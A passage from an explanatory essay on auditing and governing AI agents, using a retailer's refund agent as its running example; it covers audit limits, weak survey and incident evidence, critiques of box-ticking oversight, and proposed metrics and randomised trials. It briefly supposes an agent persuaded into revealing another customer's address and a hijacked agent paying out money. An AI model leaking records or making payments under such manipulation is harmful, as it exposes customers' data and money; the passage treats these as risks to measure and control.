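An auditor could ask the refund agent for Mrs Silva's address in the same three ways. The customer database should block the agent's access to other people's records, so each way should succeed 0% of the time, however easy the model is to persuade.

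The example has limits as evidence for audits. Its figures come from a published benchmark rather than a client's system, and it does not test for leaks from one customer to another. Eticas, which sells audits, keeps most of its severity thresholds private, so another auditor would struggle to reproduce its grades.

The results of all three kinds of examination also become outdated. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes the assumption that a system certified once will go on behaving well as the "static guardrail problem". If the retailer passes an audit in March and its supplier replaces the model in April, the audit report describes an agent the retailer no longer uses. The retailer should ask any auditor which version it tested, who chose the tests, what it wasn't allowed to see and which changes would invalidate the result. The retailer usually pays the auditor, so a reader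 should ask whether the auditor could have reported bad results without losing the client.

### Whether these programmes reduce harm

Surveys mostly measure whether a programme exists. The Cloud Security Alliance and IBM, for example, reported how many organisations had a process for retiring agents or a complete inventory of them. IBM and the sponsor of the Alliance's survey both sell tools for managing agents, so they benefit if companies feel unprepared. Even if the figures are right, an organisation with a complete inventory can still have agents that make serious errors, such as regularly paying the wrong people.

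Self-assessments of maturity are even weaker evidence. Most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey were confident in their view of their agents, despite the gaps they had found.

Incident counts have a different problem, because they depend on who looks for incidents and who reports them. Suppose one retailer makes 50 wrong refunds a month and detects 90% of them, while a competitor makes 100 and detects 20%. The first reports 45 and the second 20, so the safer company looks more than twice as dangerous. New reporting laws will have a similar effect. When New York's reporting deadline takes effect in January, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if models become no more dangerous.

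Collections of incident reports also leave out the tasks that went well. The 290 reports about agents and users' files are useful for learning how things go wrong, but nobody knows how many millions of tasks succeeded, so researchers can't use the reports to calculate a failure rate or to find out whether it fell after companies adopted a framework.

Published company cases tend to report savings. Dayos reported the money it saved on software licences, and Cyber Sierra reported the hours its agent saved on questionnaires. Neither reported how many harmful mistakes happened before and after. The companies described their own results without a comparison group, and a firm whose agent had caused a customer serious losses would be unlikely to volunteer for a government showcase.

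Experiments give better evidence about individual controls. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and Yan's experiment on supervision, for instance, each compared different controls on the same actions. But both measured what people and software did in staged tasks, not how much harm customers suffered.

A whole programme of policies, registers, approvals and audits may reduce harm by less than the combined effects of its separate controls, because one control can weaken another. For instance, employees may approve requests carelessly because they expect the monitor to catch mistakes. It is still not known whether organisations with such programmes cause less harm than similar organisations without them. The case for a nine-member committee depends on the answer, but the case for a spending cap doesn't, because the most a hijacked agent can pay out under the cap is simple to calculate.

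### The charge of formal compliance

Critics suspect that many of these programmes produce documents instead of safety. Reed and colleagues argue that oversight works only if the overseers can see what the system does and have the expertise, authority and practical means to intervene. Agents are hard to observe and can't give reliable explanations of their actions. A company can satisfy a law that requires oversight by appointing an overseer and writing a procedure, while still controlling very little. In their view, the AI Act's detailed list of processes encourages this by turning compliance into box-ticking.

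Khan and colleagues similarly complain that NIST's framework lacks measures for problems specific to agents, such as unsafe combinations of tools, so the people in charge may fall back on checklists. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in setting standards under the AI Act, and providers' wide discretion in applying them, could weaken the constraints on agents. The law can also discourage companies from monitoring thoroughly, because the records can count against them.

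Recent incidents support the reply that documented duties make failures traceable. The public knows how many Instagram accounts strangers may have taken over because Meta had to notify state authorities. Journalists could reconstruct the Medicare breach almost to the minute because a public agency had kept its e-mails and parliament obtained them. If the law had not required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, the Commission could not have established that the company had failed to do so.

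Traceability comes too late for the first victims, and it helps later ones only if somebody reads the records and changes something. Most of these examples concern disclosure after a company had already failed. Still, the critics' charge is much stronger against policies and certificates, which record what a company intends to do, than against payment logs, which record what happened and can be used to prove the company wrong. For example, if an employee approved forty changes of bank details in two minutes, the approval form would be complete, but the times in the log would be evidence that nobody read the requests.

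Regulators can reduce the incentive to stay ignorant of faults by treating a missing log more severely than a log showing a fault the company found and fixed. The British and Texan rules on self-reporting move towards this approach. The retailer can do something similar by never punishing employees for reporting the refund agent's mistakes.

### Measures that would show an effect

Khan and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to detect a problem, whether the controls contain it and how severe the remaining harm is. They suggest these mainly for tests before deployment, but the retailer could track them in live use too, together with the costs to honest customers:

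| Measure | Improvement | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds per 10,000 | Falls from 50 to 25 | The retailer may be detecting fewer of them |
| Time from the first wrong payment to shutdown | Falls from eight hours to 30 minutes | It excludes incidents nobody discovered |
| Customers' money lost for good | Falls from one year to the next | One large fraud can outweigh everything else |
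| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Rises from 60% to 80% | Reviewers may have learned to recognise them |
| Honest claims refused | Doesn't rise | Some refused customers never complain |

A fall in these figures after the retailer adopts a framework wouldn't prove that the framework caused it. The supplier might have improved its model in the same month, or a gang of fraudsters might have moved to another shop. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones has a similar flaw, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

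Random assignment would solve this for controls that the retailer can apply to some cases and not others. It could send half its refunds, chosen at random, through a new check and compare the two halves' error rates. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.5% to 0.25% takes about 9,400 refunds in each group. The retailer handles that many in two months. It would also need a way to find out afterwards which refunds were wrong, and would have to search equally hard in both groups.

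The same experiment on changes of bank details, where mistakes do the most harm, would take one retailer nearly eight years at 200 changes a month. Forty similar retailers could together collect as many cases in under three months. They would have to define errors the same way and share figures they would rather keep private, so an insurer or a regulator is better placed to run the study than any one company.
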